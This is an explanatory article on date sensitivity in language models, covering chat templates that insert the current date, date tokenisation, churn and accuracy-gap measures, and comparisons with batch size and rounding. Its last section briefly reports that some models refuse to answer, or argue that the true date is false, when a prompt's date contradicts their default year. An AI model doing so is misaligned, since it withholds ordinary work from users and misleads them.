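# How dates and other small numbers in prompts change language model outputs

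## How dates reach a model and how sensitivity to them is measured

Date sensitivity is the dependence of a language model's output on the dates in its prompt. Some of this dependence is appropriate, since the answer to a question about someone's age changes every year. Researchers have mostly studied the inappropriate part. For example, a model can solve an algebra problem under one date and fail it under another, although nothing in the problem refers to time. Several effects fit this description. The current date can change individual answers at random. A model can favour certain years because they are frequent in its training data, or associate particular months with other things. It may recall the outcome of a past event when asked to predict it. Its estimates for successive deadlines can be in an impossible order, and it might treat odd and even numbers differently. Large experiments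 from 2026 cover the current date in benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, but there is little work on odd and even numbers.

### From text to answer

A tokeniser, a fixed program that ships with the model, first splits the prompt into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token, so the same input on the same set-up should give the same output. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) confirmed this for the six open models they studied, whose repeated runs matched byte for byte when the date and everything else were fixed. In *Dating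 the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) also found no variation between runs at a fixed date. If changing only the date in such a set-up changes the answer, the date is the cause.

A date can change an answer more easily when the competing tokens have similar probabilities. On a multiple-choice test, the software often puts "Answer:" after the question and scores whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability, without generating any text. If A has a probability of 0.41 and B has 0.40, a tiny change anywhere earlier in the prompt can reverse their order. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues examined this on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, by putting each date of 2024 before the questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, gave an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same all year and 42% to answers that varied. All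 nine models they tested were less confident on the answers that varied, but a high probability does not guarantee a stable answer. Google's Gemma 3 4B averaged 89% on answers that changed.

A small change in the prompt has more chances to alter a longer output, because each token becomes input for the ones after it. Zahran and colleagues report that, on one programming problem, the model SmolLM3 reasoned about cars on a "straight" road when the prompt's date was 14 June 2026 and on an "infinitely long" one when the date was in the year 3304. It produced working code with the first date but never got to writing code with the second.

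Some of a chat model's input does not come from the user. The system prompt is text placed before the user's message, and the user often doesn't see it. A chat template, which is code that ships with the model, formats the system prompt and the messages into the model's input and may add lines of its own. One such line gives the current date, meaning the date the prompt gives as today's, whether or not it is correct. Another gives the knowledge cutoff, which is the date the model's training data ends, or the date the template states for this.

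### Four places for a date

Of the dates in a prompt, users are least likely to notice the current date in the template. Zahran and colleagues read the templates of six open models and found that all six print a date and a cutoff. In five of them, the code takes the date from the computer's clock, so the same evaluation sends a different prompt each day. The table shows those five, with the study's baseline dates as examples.

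| Model | Date as the template prints it | Stated cutoff | Tokens for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 14 Jul 2026 | December 2023 | one for the day, one for the month, two for the year |
| SmolLM3 3B (Hugging Face) | 14 June 2026 | June 2025 | one for the day, one for the month, two for the year |
| Granite 3.3 8B (IBM) | July 14, 2026 | April 2024 | one for the month, one per digit for day and year |
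| Mistral Small 24B (Mistral AI) | 2026-06-17 | 1 October 2023 | one per digit |
| gpt-oss 20B (OpenAI) | 2026-06-17 | June 2024 | one for the day, one for the month, two for the year |

Llama 3.1 is the exception because its template always prints 26 July 2024 unless the calling program supplies another date. This keeps the input stable, but the stated date is wrong. Granite and Mistral put the date in a default system message, so it disappears when a developer writes a different one. Even if a template has no date, a company that hosts the model can add one on its servers. Qwen3's default template has no date, yet the model correctly gave the day as 10 July 2026 when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reached it through the provider OpenRouter with an empty system prompt and no tools or internet access.

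Users can also state a date ("Today is 3 March"), which may contradict the template's. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) gives an example in which the user writes that a concert due on 05/01/1943 has moved by two days "to today", and asks for the date 40 days ago. One answer takes today to be 1 August 2024 and correctly counts back to 22 June 2024. The other accepts that the year is 1943 but makes a mistake when adding the two days and gives 24 May 1943. The correct answer is 24 March 1943 if the date is read month first, as the user's requested format suggests. Marking both answers only as wrong would hide the fact that the first used the wrong current date and the second made an arithmetic error.

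A date can also be part of the question, as a deadline ("by June"), a horizon ("within five years") or a quantity to calculate with, and the model then needs it to answer. The remaining place is a document that the user supplies, such as an article with a date line or an email with a time stamp. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) includes a task close to this case. It has 500 questions that each come with a passage, such as which team Omid Namazi played for on 06/10/1990, and writing the dates in six formats produced 3,000 items. The task tests whether a model can match a date to facts in a text, but not whether the date at the head of a memo makes the memo seem more or less credible.

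A single prompt can contain four different dates: a template date in July 2026, a user's "today is 3 March", an attached report from 2023 and a deadline in December. An experimenter who changes one of them has to keep the others fixed and decide beforehand what effect the change should have on the output.

### How tokenisers cut dates

The table's last column shows that models have no common scheme for splitting dates into tokens. Llama 3 models use one token each for the day and the month and two for the year, while Mistral uses one token per digit. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, splits "2002" into "200" and "2", as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* Under that scheme, going from 2020 to 2021 changes one token, but going from 2019 to 2020 changes both, even though each is a one-year step.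 The last digit also gets its own token, which matters for the later question of whether odd and even years get different answers.

In *DateLogicQA*, Bhatia, Tang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to connect date formats with errors. They wrote 190 questions in seven date formats, and four of the researchers graded 12 models' answers by hand. GPT-4-turbo did best, with 63% correct. Across models, accuracy was higher for formats with a written month (57% for "1616, April 23" and 54% for "23April1616") than for formats that number the days of the year (34% for "113/1616" and 31% for "1616/113"). The graders also distinguished between misreading the date but still reaching the right answer and reading it correctly but reasoning badly from it. Models answered 51% of commonsense questions and 37% of numerical ones correctly.

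These figures come from models of 2024 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to how well current models would score. Some of the questions are also flawed. One asks how many years have passed since the first iPhone came out in 2007, which has no fixed answer unless the prompt gives a current date. Another asks for the day six months before day 273 of 2040 and lists 30 March as correct, but 2040 is a leap year, so the answer is 29 March. Models did worst on present-day dates (35%, against 44% for the past and 50% for the future), but this result is hard to interpret because the questions for the three periods differ in much more than their dates.

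In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia and colleagues then tried to measure the damage that splitting does. Their date fragmentation ratio compares a tokeniser's pieces with an ideal division into year, month and day:

F = 0.10 × S + 0.10 × D + 0.05 × (N − N₀) + 0.30 × θ

S is 1 if the tokeniser splits a year, month or day, and D is 1 if it loses a separator such as a slash. N is the number of pieces and N₀ is the ideal number. θ is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of pieces, so it runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. For example, the ideal pieces of 10271606 (27 October 1606) are 10, 27 and 1606. Llama 3 produces 102, 716 and 06, which is also three pieces, but none match the ideal ones, so F is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. Not all the printed scores follow from the formula. Qwen and Gemma split the same string into eight single digits, which should score 0.65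 but is printed as 0.55.

The ratio's correlation with accuracy on the passage questions was −0.61 across six models and four historical periods, and −0.42 across six models and six formats. Neither correlation shows that splitting causes the errors, because the models differ in size and quality, and recent dates are both easier for many tokenisers and far more common in training data. GPT-4o-mini scored 70.5% on dates from 2010 to 2025 and 58.2% on later ones, which either splitting or training frequency could explain. The number of tokens cannot fully explain the errors, because slashes add tokens but still improve accuracy. The same model scored 71.2% with DD/MM/YYYY and 61.2% with DDMMYYYY.

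Models can also put the pieces of a date back together. Bhatia and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal state at each layer of four Qwen2.5 models to tell whether two date strings meant the same day. They then looked for the first layer at which the classifier passed 80%. On dates from 1600 to 2010, that was layer 12 in the smallest model and layer 4 in the largest, so they conclude that larger models recover dates sooner. Their results for 2010 to 2025 do not fit this well, because the smallest model never reached 80% and the other three needed 16, 21 and 17 layers in order of size.

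*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a March 2026 follow-up by Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, makes splitting look even less important, at least in English. They wrote 750 questions in five languages, with four date formats per language, for 15,000 items in all, and refitted the weights of the ratio to human ratings of severity. On date arithmetic, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.17 in English, −0.89 in Arabic and −0.97 in Hausa, where a tokeniser may split even the name of the month into three. In English, accuracy correlated more strongly with how nearly the model's internal states placed dates along a straight line (0.77). These are again correlations, and only two of the languages are low-resource. The accuracy table also appears to contain a copying error, since OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B have identical scores in all five languages.

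Splitting is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that answers to English prompts change with the date. These benchmarks also test only whether a model can read a date that the answer requires, and not how a date affects answers that don't depend on it.

### When a change counts as an artefact

A date artefact is a change that a date causes in a model's output when the date should not affect the answer, or should affect it differently. What "should" means depends on the question, and there are three standards for judging it.

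When a question doesn't depend on the date, changing the date in the prompt should not change the answer. Zahran and colleagues give the example of finding all zeros of x² + 1 in arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. The answer is x = 1. Llama 3.2 3B found it when the template's date was 12 February 2025. When the date was 10 February 2025, the model computed 1² + 1 = 2, did not reduce the 2 to 0, and concluded that there were no zeros. This difference is a clear artefact because the date is irrelevant to the problem.

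Before applying the standard to a whole benchmark, researchers need some assurance that none of its questions depends on the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had gpt-oss 120B classify all of the nearly 29,000 questions in their eight test sets, and it marked none as time-dependent. They used only this one model and report no human check, but a few misclassified questions could hardly explain changes on algebra and word problems.

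When dates imply an order, a model's answers should follow it. An event cannot be less likely to happen by June than by March of the same year, because anything that has happened by March has also happened by June. For example, an event with a steady 5% chance each month has a 14% chance of occurring within three months and a 26% chance within six. A model that gives 30% for March and 20% for June has made a mistake, and a tester can establish this without waiting for the outcome. The current date also matters. "By June" leaves five months when the question is asked in January but only a few weeks in May, so a model may reasonably give a lower probability in May than it did in January.

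When the correct answer depends on the date, the model's answer should change with it. "Who is the US president?" has the answer Joe Biden on 10 January 2025 and Donald Trump on 10 February 2025. The name should change once, at the inauguration on 20 January, and should not vary between two days in February. A model whose training data ends in December 2023 has no record of who won the 2024 election. If the prompt gives a 2026 date, the best answer names the last president in that data and adds that this may be out of date, so the date should affect how certain the answer is. A model can also fail by not changing an answer that should change, and a test that checks only for unwanted changes will not detect this. Some updates are only partial. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a year in the system prompt changed the year that models stated but hardly changed the tense of their verbs.

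### Accuracy gap, churn and output divergence

The accuracy gap is the difference in overall score between two dates, or between the best and worst of many. These two measures give very different numbers from the same data. If scores are normally distributed and independent across dates, two random dates differ on average by about 1.1 standard deviations, and the best and worst of 365 differ by nearly six. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report gaps between the best and worst date of a year, while Zahran and colleagues mostly report averages over pairs of dates, so the first group's larger figures do not show that its models were more sensitive.

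Churn is the share of test items that switch between correct and incorrect when only the date changes. It can be high while the accuracy gap is small, because gains and losses cancel. Take a test of 96 items, the size that Zahran and colleagues used, and let 6 items flip between two dates, close to the median rate they measured. Churn is 6 out of 96, or 6.25%. If all six flips went from right to wrong, the score would fall by the same 6.25 points. Suppose instead that each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, independently of the others. There are 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of gains and losses:

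- 20 patterns have three of each, and the score does not move.
- 30 patterns give a net change of 2 items.
- 12 patterns give a net change of 4 items.
- 2 patterns give a net change of 6 items.

The expected size of the net change is (30 × 2 + 12 × 4 + 2 × 6) / 64 = 1.9 items, or about 2 points. In almost a third of cases, the score is the same under both dates even though six answers flipped. The expected size grows roughly with the square root of the number of flips, so with 24 flips it would be only 3.9 items.

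For two ordinary dates, it is reasonable to assume that a flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, since there is no reason to expect either date to produce better answers. It is less safe to assume that flips are independent. If a particular date makes a model refuse to answer, most flips will be losses and the score will drop by almost as much as the churn. The direction of the flips is therefore worth reporting, though a small test provides little evidence about it. With six flips, a split at least as lopsided as five to one occurs by chance 22% of the time. Churn also excludes changes from one wrong answer to another.

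Output divergence picks up changes that reach neither the score nor the answer. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities P under one date with the probabilities Q under another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over all tokens x in the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Zahran and colleagues compute it at up to 128 positions of the text that the model produced under the baseline date, then take a weighted average in which each position's weight is the previous one divided by 1.1. The 25th token has about a tenth of the first token's weight, so the measure mostly reflects how the answer begins.

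A large divergence does not always mean that the preferred answer changed. If two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 under one date and 0.4 and 0.6 under another, the preferred answer changes and the divergence (with natural logarithms) is 0.08. If the probabilities go from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.80 and 0.20, the preferred answer stays the same but the divergence is 0.18. Calculating the divergence requires the model's full probabilities, which researchers can get from open models but seldom from those behind a commercial interface.

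## Benchmark scores when only the current date changes

Two studies have tested how benchmark scores change when only the current date changes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran nine models with every date of 2024 and compared total scores. Zahran and colleagues used fewer dates but recorded which individual answers changed, so they could count gains and losses that cancel out in a total. The date affected every model in both studies. The two groups seem to disagree about whether the date matters more than other incidental settings, such as the number of prompts the software processes at once, and about whether particular months or years have their own effects. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

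### Every date of 2024 on six datasets

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put "Current date:" and a date in the system prompt, in the same format for all nine models, including those whose own templates print no date. Three of their six datasets are multiple-choice: MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science) and ARC-Challenge (school science). On these the model writes nothing, and the software takes the answer letter with the highest probability. On the other three, the model answers school-level math word problems (GSM8K), writes short Python functions that are run against tests (HumanEval), and translates from English into German, Finnish and Czech.

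On the multiple-choice sets, the accuracy gap between the best and worst date averaged 2.5 points. The largest was 6.1 points, for gpt-oss 120B on GPQA. On GSM8K, the gap averaged 7.75 points and reached 14.4, again for gpt-oss 120B. On HumanEval, it averaged 4.8 points and reached 7.3. BLEU, the usual translation score, measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. It changed by up to 2.84 points, which is large because translation researchers often report improvements of a fraction of a point.

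In three of the four model families tested at two sizes, the larger model's GSM8K score varied less with the date. Gemma 3's gap, for example, fell from 8.3 points at 4B to 3.0 at 27B. The exception was gpt-oss, whose gap grew from 12.9 points at 20B to 14.4 at 120B, which fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are not protected.

Two common prompting techniques did not remove the effect. Putting five solved examples before each multiple-choice question reduced the average gap only from 2.52 to 2.27 points, narrowing it for five of the nine models and widening it for four. The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering MMLU questions. They expected this to make the date matter less, but the scores varied more across the year than when the model only chose a letter.

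The date also changed how models ranked. On MMLU, Qwen3-Next 80B ranked first, ahead of gpt-oss 120B, with 26 June 2024 in the prompt, but second with 27 June. Llama 3.1 70B rose from fifth place to third with the same change. The models' scores were already close without a date in the prompt, at 83.3% and 82.6% for the top two and 79.8% and 79.4% for the third and fourth.

### What the gaps amount to in questions

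The expected gap between the best and worst date grows as more dates are tested, even if no date has a lasting effect. It is 1.1 standard deviations with two dates, 2.7 with seven, 3.5 with fifteen and about 5.9 with a full year. An average gap of 2.5 points over 2024 therefore suggests a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so two randomly chosen days would typically differ by about half a point.

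The researchers probably used only 285 MMLU questions, which would be five from each of its 57 subjects, and a tenth of GSM8K. The paper's appendix lists 14,042 questions for MMLU and 1,319 for GSM8K, the sizes of the full test sets, but the printed gaps do not fit those numbers. One question in 14,042 is worth 0.007 points, so almost any gap with two decimals would be possible. Yet 16 of the 18 MMLU gaps (nine models, with and without solved examples) are whole multiples of 1/285, or 0.35 points. By chance, only about one value in 35 would be. On GSM8K, eight of nine gaps are whole multiples of 1/132.

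| Dataset | Questions listed | Questions that fit the gaps | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) | Largest gap in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 285 | 2.30 | 3.51 | 10 |
| GPQA | 198 | 198 | 3.80 | 6.06 | 12 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | about 298 | 1.46 | 2.53 | 7 or 8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 132 | 7.75 | 14.42 | 19 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 164 | 4.81 | 7.32 | 12 |

The table shows gaps for prompts without solved examples. Only 12 of the 18 gaps on ARC-Challenge are consistent with a set of 298 questions. Three of the 18 on GPQA are not consistent with 198 questions, even though that is its full size, so some printed values are probably slightly off. The MMLU scores without a date fit a set of 285 questions no better than chance and may come from a larger set. Still, the gaps on MMLU and GSM8K are far too regular to come from the full sets.

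If a date change affects each question independently, the gap in points is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. The full MMLU is 49 times as large as the 285-question sample, so its average gap would be about a seventh of the reported one, or 0.3 points. On the full GSM8K, the average gap would fall from 7.75 to about 2.5 points. The same models would look much more stable on the full benchmarks, even though they were just as sensitive to dates. GSM8K's smaller sample explains only part of the difference between its gap and MMLU's. On 132 questions, the average MMLU gap would be about 3.4 points, still less than half the GSM8K figure.

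Random sampling could account for much of the rest. The multiple-choice scores involve no randomness, but for mathematics, code, translation and chain-of-thought, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used each model's default sampling settings, under which the software normally draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. They fixed the seed, so every run used the same random numbers and repeated runs agreed. But a new date shifts the probabilities a little, so the same random number can select a different token. The remainder of the answer is then effectively a new random attempt.

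Changing only the seed can change a score substantially. Suppose that a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each of 32 problems in a set of 132 and always gets the same result on the other 100. Its score then has a standard deviation of √(32 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 2.3 problems, and the best and worst of 366 attempts differ by about 13 problems, or 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's gap on GSM8K was also 13 problems. The invented example isn't evidence about Llama, but it shows why the experiment needs a control in which the date stays fixed and the seed changes, which the paper does not report. The chain-of-thought result has the same weakness, because it compares a random procedure with one that has no randomness.

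### GPT-5.1 over one week

Outside researchers who use a proprietary model through a company's application programming interface (API) cannot set the date that the company adds to their prompts. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore tested a fixed version of GPT-5.1 on each of the seven days from 3 to 9 December 2025, as the real date changed. They left the system prompt empty, turned reasoning off and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Scores varied between days by up to 4 points on GPQA, or about eight questions. They ran every test twice each day, and the two scores matched in all 21 pairs.

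The matching pairs make random noise an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out a change on the company's servers between days. The variation also seems larger than in the open models. A gap of 4 points over seven dates suggests a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, while the same calculation gives about 0.6 for the average open model on GPQA over the whole year and 1.0 for the most variable one. Either GPT-5.1 is unusually sensitive to dates or something else changed that week, although seven days are too few to estimate the spread well.

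Some evidence suggests that the performance of models behind an API also varies for reasons other than the date. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Across 6,930 answers, they found no long-term trend but attributed about 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages to daily and weekly cycles. They suggest that the company may use processing that takes less computation when its servers are busy. A hidden date could contribute to differences between days of the week, but not between the morning and afternoon of one day.

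However, the cycles are hard to separate from noise. Each average of ten answers has a standard error of about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while each cycle has an amplitude of about 0.015. A second set of daily tests, *GardenBench* (2026), also shows scores moving from day to day without a trend. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August but scored lower on 23 and 26 August. The date, the server load and any random sampling all varied together, so these results cannot identify the cause. For GPT-5.1, tests just before and just after the date changes at midnight would be more informative than tests a day apart.

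### Answers that flip between plausible dates

Zahran and colleagues ran six open models on their own hardware with greedy decoding, which avoided both unknown servers and random sampling. They tested each model on 96 items from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K, HumanEval, a part of MMLU, and IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as "use no commas". The MMLU part covers only four subjects, and 75 of its 96 questions are on anatomy or astronomy. Unlike Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, they had the models write out their answers on MMLU, as on the other benchmarks.

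The test used nine plausible dates: a baseline in June or July 2026 and eight random dates from 2024 to 2026. Average churn over the 36 pairs of dates had a median of 6.6%, or about six of 96 items, across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and a maximum of 23.7%. The average change in accuracy was much smaller, with a median of 2.3 points and a maximum of 5.0.

These figures are close to what random gains and losses would produce. SmolLM3 flipped 20.5% of its HumanEval items, or about 20 items. If gains and losses are equally likely, the expected net change is about 3.5 items, or 3.7 points, in either direction. The measured change was 3.5 points. The model solved different problems under different dates without becoming clearly better or worse at programming.

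The table gives churn for each model, averaged over the four benchmarks. The last column counts answers whose text differed in any way between two plausible dates.

| Model | Churn, two plausible dates | Churn, consecutive days | Churn, batch size 8 or 32 | Answers with different text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 68% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% | 68% |
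| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% | 69% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 38% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 81% |

Moving the date by one day produced a median churn of 4.3%, with a range of 1.0% to 22.9%. The test used three pairs of neighbouring days, such as 10 and 11 February 2025, whose prompts differed in exactly one token. On MMLU and GSM8K, the models changed their final answer on about 1.4 times as many items as were counted as churn, because churn excludes changes from one wrong answer to another.

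To look for worse pairs, Zahran and colleagues measured output divergence for all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 and added the six with the highest divergence for each model. Among the resulting 14 or 15 dates, the pair with the most flips differed on a median of 12.0% of items, and the widest accuracy gap had a median of 6.2 points. That gap is no larger than we would expect from ordinary variation between dates. An average difference of 2.3 points between two dates implies a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the best and worst of fifteen such scores would differ by about 7 points.

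gpt-oss 20B passed 72.9% of the 96 IFEval items under one plausible date and 49.0% under another, 2 February 2024, a difference of 23 items. Under the February date, 42 answers never finished, compared with 28 under the baseline date, and Zahran and colleagues counted every unfinished answer as wrong. The model mostly failed by repeating itself until it reached the output limit. Making the limit four times as long changed the baseline score by only about 3 points, so a short limit was not the main problem.

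No plausible date lowered any model's accuracy significantly below its baseline after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. With 96 items, they could easily have missed a loss of a few points. They found significant losses only when they searched for damaging dates in any year, and only in the two Llama models.

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss 20B on GSM8K, so their results can be roughly compared. For Llama, the gap among fifteen dates was 6.2 points on 96 items. Adjusted to 366 dates and 132 items, this is about 9 points, close to the 9.9 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report. For gpt-oss, the adjusted gap is about 6 points, but they report 12.9. Random sampling in their study may explain the difference. The adjustment is approximate because six of the fifteen dates were chosen because they changed the output most.

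### How one changed token alters a long answer

Changing the date is more likely to change at least one token in a longer answer. If a new date changes each token with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one token changes in an answer of n tokens is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 0.3% for 3 tokens, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. After the first change, later tokens can differ even where the date itself would have had no effect.

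Outputs change mainly where two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* without changing the prompt. They varied the type and number of processors and the batch size, which altered only how the computer rounded its numbers. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another set-up, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word. More than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point across set-ups when it used BF16, a common 16-bit number format, compared with only 2.2% when it used the more precise 32-bit format.

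*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding hardly affected probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. This agrees with the finding that models are less confident on the multiple-choice answers that vary with the date. A small shift from either rounding or a date can reverse only a close choice.

Most changed texts still lead to the same result. In Zahran and colleagues' study, the final text differed in a median of 75% of comparisons between two plausible dates, but only 6.6% of items changed between correct and incorrect. A model can word a calculation differently and still reach the right number, but the answer flips when the change affects a step the answer depends on. For example, Mistral Small was asked whether x² − 12 meets Eisenstein's criterion, a test that can show that a polynomial can't be factored using rational coefficients.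 The criterion requires a prime that divides 12 but whose square does not, such as 3. With 10 February 2025 in the prompt, the model found 3 and answered correctly. With 25 November 2025, it wrongly accepted 2 as well, added a false rule that the prime must be unique, and chose the wrong option.

Across the six models, the worst pair of plausible dates flipped an average of 22% of items on IFEval, 13% on MMLU, 11% on HumanEval and 10% on GSM8K. IFEval probably has the highest rate because a single comma or missing keyword can fail an otherwise good answer. GSM8K has the lowest rate even though it requires several steps of reasoning, so length alone does not determine how often answers flip. Most of these models solve over 85% of GSM8K problems, so they may be uncertain on only a few. In the other study, GSM8K had much wider gaps than MMLU. The reversed order here is another sign that sampling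 and set size inflated those gaps.

### Comparison with batch size, precision and wording

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which a computer evaluates as 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In software that runs language models, the order depends partly on batch size, the number of prompts processed together. A model can therefore compute slightly different probabilities for the same prompt in a batch of 8 than in a batch of 32. On a company's server, the batch size varies with how many other people are using the model.

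Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the date with several such settings for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. They used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the accuracy divided by its mean. The last column converts this into a number of questions, assuming a 285-question test and about 67% accuracy.

| What changed | Number of settings | Variation in accuracy | Standard deviation in questions |
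|---|---|---|---|
| Current date | 366 | 0.78% | 1.5 |
| Batch size | 8 | 0.61% | 1.2 |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 0.52% | 1.0 |
| Type of processor | 3 | 0.48% | 0.9 |
| Order of the answer options | 5 | 0.75% | 1.4 |
| Wording of the system prompt | 6 | 0.78% | 1.5 |

They conclude that the date has a larger effect than batch size, precision or hardware. But the date's effect is larger than that of batch size by only about a third of one question, and the estimate for batch size rests on eight scores. If the scores are normally distributed, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.2%, which includes the date's 0.78%. The figures for precision and hardware are even less certain because each is based on only three settings. The data are therefore as consistent with equal effects as with a larger effect of the date.

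Zahran and colleagues found that changing the date by one day flipped a median of 4.3% of items, almost the same as the 4.2% flipped by changing the batch size from 32 to 8 at a fixed date. Their comparison deserves more weight because it covers six models and 24 combinations instead of one model on one dataset.

The results on wording make it harder to argue that dates are special. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried six system prompts, including an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and a longer description of an expert at multiple-choice questions. Accuracy varied by 0.78%, exactly as much as with the date, although six wordings again give only a rough estimate. Calibration error, the difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, varied more with the wording (3.5%) than with the date (2.6%). In a preliminary test, changing the user's stated location had an effect of similar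 size.

Zahran and colleagues suggest that developers may train models with a fixed system prompt, which would make the models sensitive to any change in it. This might be true, but changing the batch size, which does not alter the prompt, flips about as many answers as changing the date by one day. Near-ties between tokens can explain both results without any assumption about training. Zahran and colleagues do not claim that the date is special, and the only other part of the prompt they changed was the stated knowledge cutoff. They studied the date because a researcher can keep the wording and the batch size fixed, but a template that inserts the current date changes the prompt every day without anyone editing it.

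The table of churn by model supports this general explanation for four of the six models. In SmolLM3, Granite, Mistral and gpt-oss, changing the date by one day flipped about as many items as changing it by months or years. If these models were responding to the meaning of the date, a larger change in time should usually have had a larger effect. In the two Llama models, a one-day change flipped only about half as many items as a change between two random plausible dates, so for them it matters which dates are in the prompt.

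### Which part of the date matters

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no "good" date for answering multiple-choice questions. Across 27 combinations of model and dataset, the median correlation between accuracy and the date's position in the year was 0.02. They also tested whether a date that raises a model's score on one dataset raises its score on another, or raises other models' scores on the same dataset. In both cases, the two scores moved in the same direction on 51% of dates, where chance would give 50%. An evaluator therefore cannot choose a date that favours all models.

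At least some models' scores trended up or down over the year on some datasets. Correlations between score and time of year ranged from −0.40 to 0.53, and with 366 independent dates, chance would rarely produce one beyond ±0.10. The median correlation was close to zero because the trends had no common direction.

Zahran and colleagues looked for patterns in output divergence, rather than accuracy, across all 1,096 dates in the three-year window. In the two Llama models, the month explained 41% to 63% of the variation in divergence (on a logarithmic scale), while the year explained 3% to 11%. January dates moved Llama 3.2 3B's output five times as far from the baseline as its median date, and December dates moved it about twice as far. The year explained 83% to 95% of the variation in Mistral Small and 44% to 67% in gpt-oss 20B. They found no pattern in SmolLM3, where the divergence was no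 larger than the rounding noise.

The two sets of results are compatible. A correlation with the time of year detects a steady rise or fall from January to December, but not a pattern in which both ends of the year differ from the middle, as in the Llama models. A study of 2024 alone also cannot detect differences between years. Most importantly, a large divergence has no fixed direction and need not affect accuracy. In 21 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the dates with the highest divergence lowered accuracy no more than random dates did. The exceptions were gpt-oss on IFEval and Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU and IFEval, where these dates lowered accuracy by between 2.8 and 5.6 points on average.

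The reason for the monthly pattern is uncertain. Llama's template gives December 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, so the model might respond to months close to the cutoff. But the date with the largest effect on Llama 3.1 8B on IFEval was 17 January 2026, two years after the cutoff, which suggests that closeness to the cutoff is not the whole explanation. The choice of baseline might also explain the pattern. Zahran and colleagues measured every divergence for the Llama models from a date in July 2026, and January is about as far from July as a month can be. The same problem affects Mistral and gpt-oss. Their baseline was in June 2026, and the dates with the largest effects were all in 2024, the most distant year in the window. Repeating the measurement from a baseline in January 2024 would help show whether these months and years have effects of their own or are simply far from the baseline.

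## Years a model takes for the present and dates it disbelieves

Changing the date in a prompt can change a model's answers even when the model isn't responding to what the date means, but the meaning can matter too. A model learns from its training text which years writers describe as past and which as future, so it has a default year for the present even when the prompt gives no date. If the prompt contradicts this default, some models repeat the new date when asked but keep writing as if the default year still applied. Others refuse to answer, and a few deployed models have produced arguments that the true date is false.

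### Why some years are more common in training data

Writers keep mentioning a year after it ends, so recent years are under-represented in any collection of text. Suppose every year gets 50 mentions while it lasts, 30 in the following year and 20 in the year after that. A collection that ends in December 2023 then has 100 mentions of 2021, 80 of 2022 and 50 of 2023, even though each year eventually gets 100.

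The amount of text from each period also matters. OLMo 2 learns first from a general web corpus and then from a smaller, curated one. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted the phrase "In [year]" in both, for every year from 1900 to 2100. The most frequent year was 2008 in the web corpus and 2010 in the curated one, although the data run to 2023. A lag of two or three years can't produce peaks this old. Either the corpora contain a lot of older text or these two years attracted unusual attention, and the counts do not show which.

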